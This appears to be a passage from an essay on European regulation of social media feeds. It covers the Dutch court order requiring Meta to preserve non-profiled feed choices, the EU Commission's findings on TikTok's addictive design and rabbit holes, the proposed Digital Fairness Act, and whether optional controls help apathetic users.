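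A Dutch court case shows how platforms can offer a feed without profiling in a way that discourages people from using it. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) describes how the campaign group Bits of Freedom sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram returned users to the profiled feed each time they opened the app or moved between sections. In October 2025 the District Court of Amsterdam ordered Meta to make the setting easier to find and to keep users' choices. The judges said that making people choose repeatedly "leads to choice fatigue and an infringement of users' autonomy".

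Meta changed its apps for Dutch users in January 2026. An appeal court upheld the order in March, and Meta has since taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court.

Nobody outside the companies seems to know how many people use the right. In August 2025 the European Commission, which enforces the law against the largest platforms, invited bids for research on topics including how often users switch to a feed without profiling. The Dutch ruling may have created a useful experiment, because Meta kept about 4 per cent of users on the old design until at least mid-March, saying it needed time to fix technical problems. If Meta chose those users at random, its records could show whether a lasting and visible setting leads more people to switch, and how many switch back.

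Low uptake would be hard to interpret without such a comparison. People might like personalisation, not know about the alternative, or find the alternative too dull if, like TikTok's, it is a feed of popular videos.

### EU action on addictive design

The Commission has also begun to challenge the design of the feeds. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommender broke the Digital Services Act. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, reports that the Commission thought constantly rewarding users with new content could put them into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings "categorically false". The Commission's suggested changes included phasing out infinite scroll and introducing effective breaks at night, according to Lexology Pro's *TikTok to challenge "categorically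 false" DSA addictive design findings* (2026). In July the Commission reached similar preliminary findings about Facebook and Instagram.

On 6 November the European Commission issued another preliminary finding about TikTok, this time about "rabbit holes", in which the For You feed keeps showing someone videos about subjects such as sadness or body image. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, reports that officials described this as their first direct challenge to a major platform's engagement-based recommender. TikTok can still contest the finding. If the Commission confirms it, the company can be fined up to 6 per cent of its annual worldwide turnover.

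TikTok says it limits rabbit holes by avoiding runs of similar videos on sensitive themes. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, finds little evidence in the company's risk report that this works. The report gives the number of videos TikTok removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But the videos in a rabbit hole may break no rules, so this number doesn't measure whether users still see runs of similar videos. Isola also notes that TikTok measures how many people adopt its user controls, not what the controls achieve. Kaplan and colleagues' method could help assess their effects, since it measures what an account sees after using a control.

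These cases mostly concern compulsion and mental health. The Commission has to show that a company failed to assess or reduce certain risks, which it could do without showing that feeds make people apathetic.

On 11 November the Commission proposed a broader consumer law, the Digital Fairness Act. According to Stanciuc (2026, *Digital Fairness Act*), it would give people an off switch for addictive features. Isola expected the switch to cover autoplay and infinite scroll. This proposal and the KIDS Act, a separate proposal to protect children, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026, *From Buzzword to Legal Category*). The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on the Digital Fairness Act, so it could change considerably.

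### Restoring choice or adding a chore

Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, welcomes much of the proposal but argues that it still leaves too much of the work to users. That work is worthwhile when it makes users think about what they want, as when a woman fills a playlist with lectures before dinner. Having to reject the profiled feed every time she opens Instagram takes effort but teaches her nothing new about what she wants.

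Pressing "Not Interested" can also become a chore. In the preliminary cooking test, accounts that used the button still saw about ten cooking videos in every 200, so someone who watched 200 videos a day would have to press it about ten times a day, at least at first.

Users need to turn autoplay off only once if the app remembers their choice, but they still have to find the switch and think it worth using. Most people in Allcott and colleagues' experiment set time limits when they had the chance, though the researchers had guided them through the process. Companies could leave autoplay off by default, so that only people who wanted it would have to do anything.

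Off switches would probably help more with compulsion than with apathy. A user who regrets how long she watches has a reason to turn off infinite scroll in a calm moment, but one who has stopped caring how she spends her evenings has less reason to look for the setting. Optional controls may therefore do least for the people critics worry about most. An automatic stopping point, such as a pause after every twenty videos, would also apply to apathetic users, who wouldn't have to turn it on.

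None of these studies measured whether using a control makes people more willing to work for things outside the feed. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to one of three versions of an app for a month. One would open as usual, one would ask them to type what they wanted to watch, and one would ask them to copy a random phrase of about the same length. The researchers would then measure everyone's willingness to work for rewards unrelated to the feed. If typing a request increased that willingness but copying a phrase did not, the benefit probably came from deciding what to watch. If both increased it equally, the delay or extra effort may have been enough. If neither increased it, the extra typing was probably just an inconvenience.
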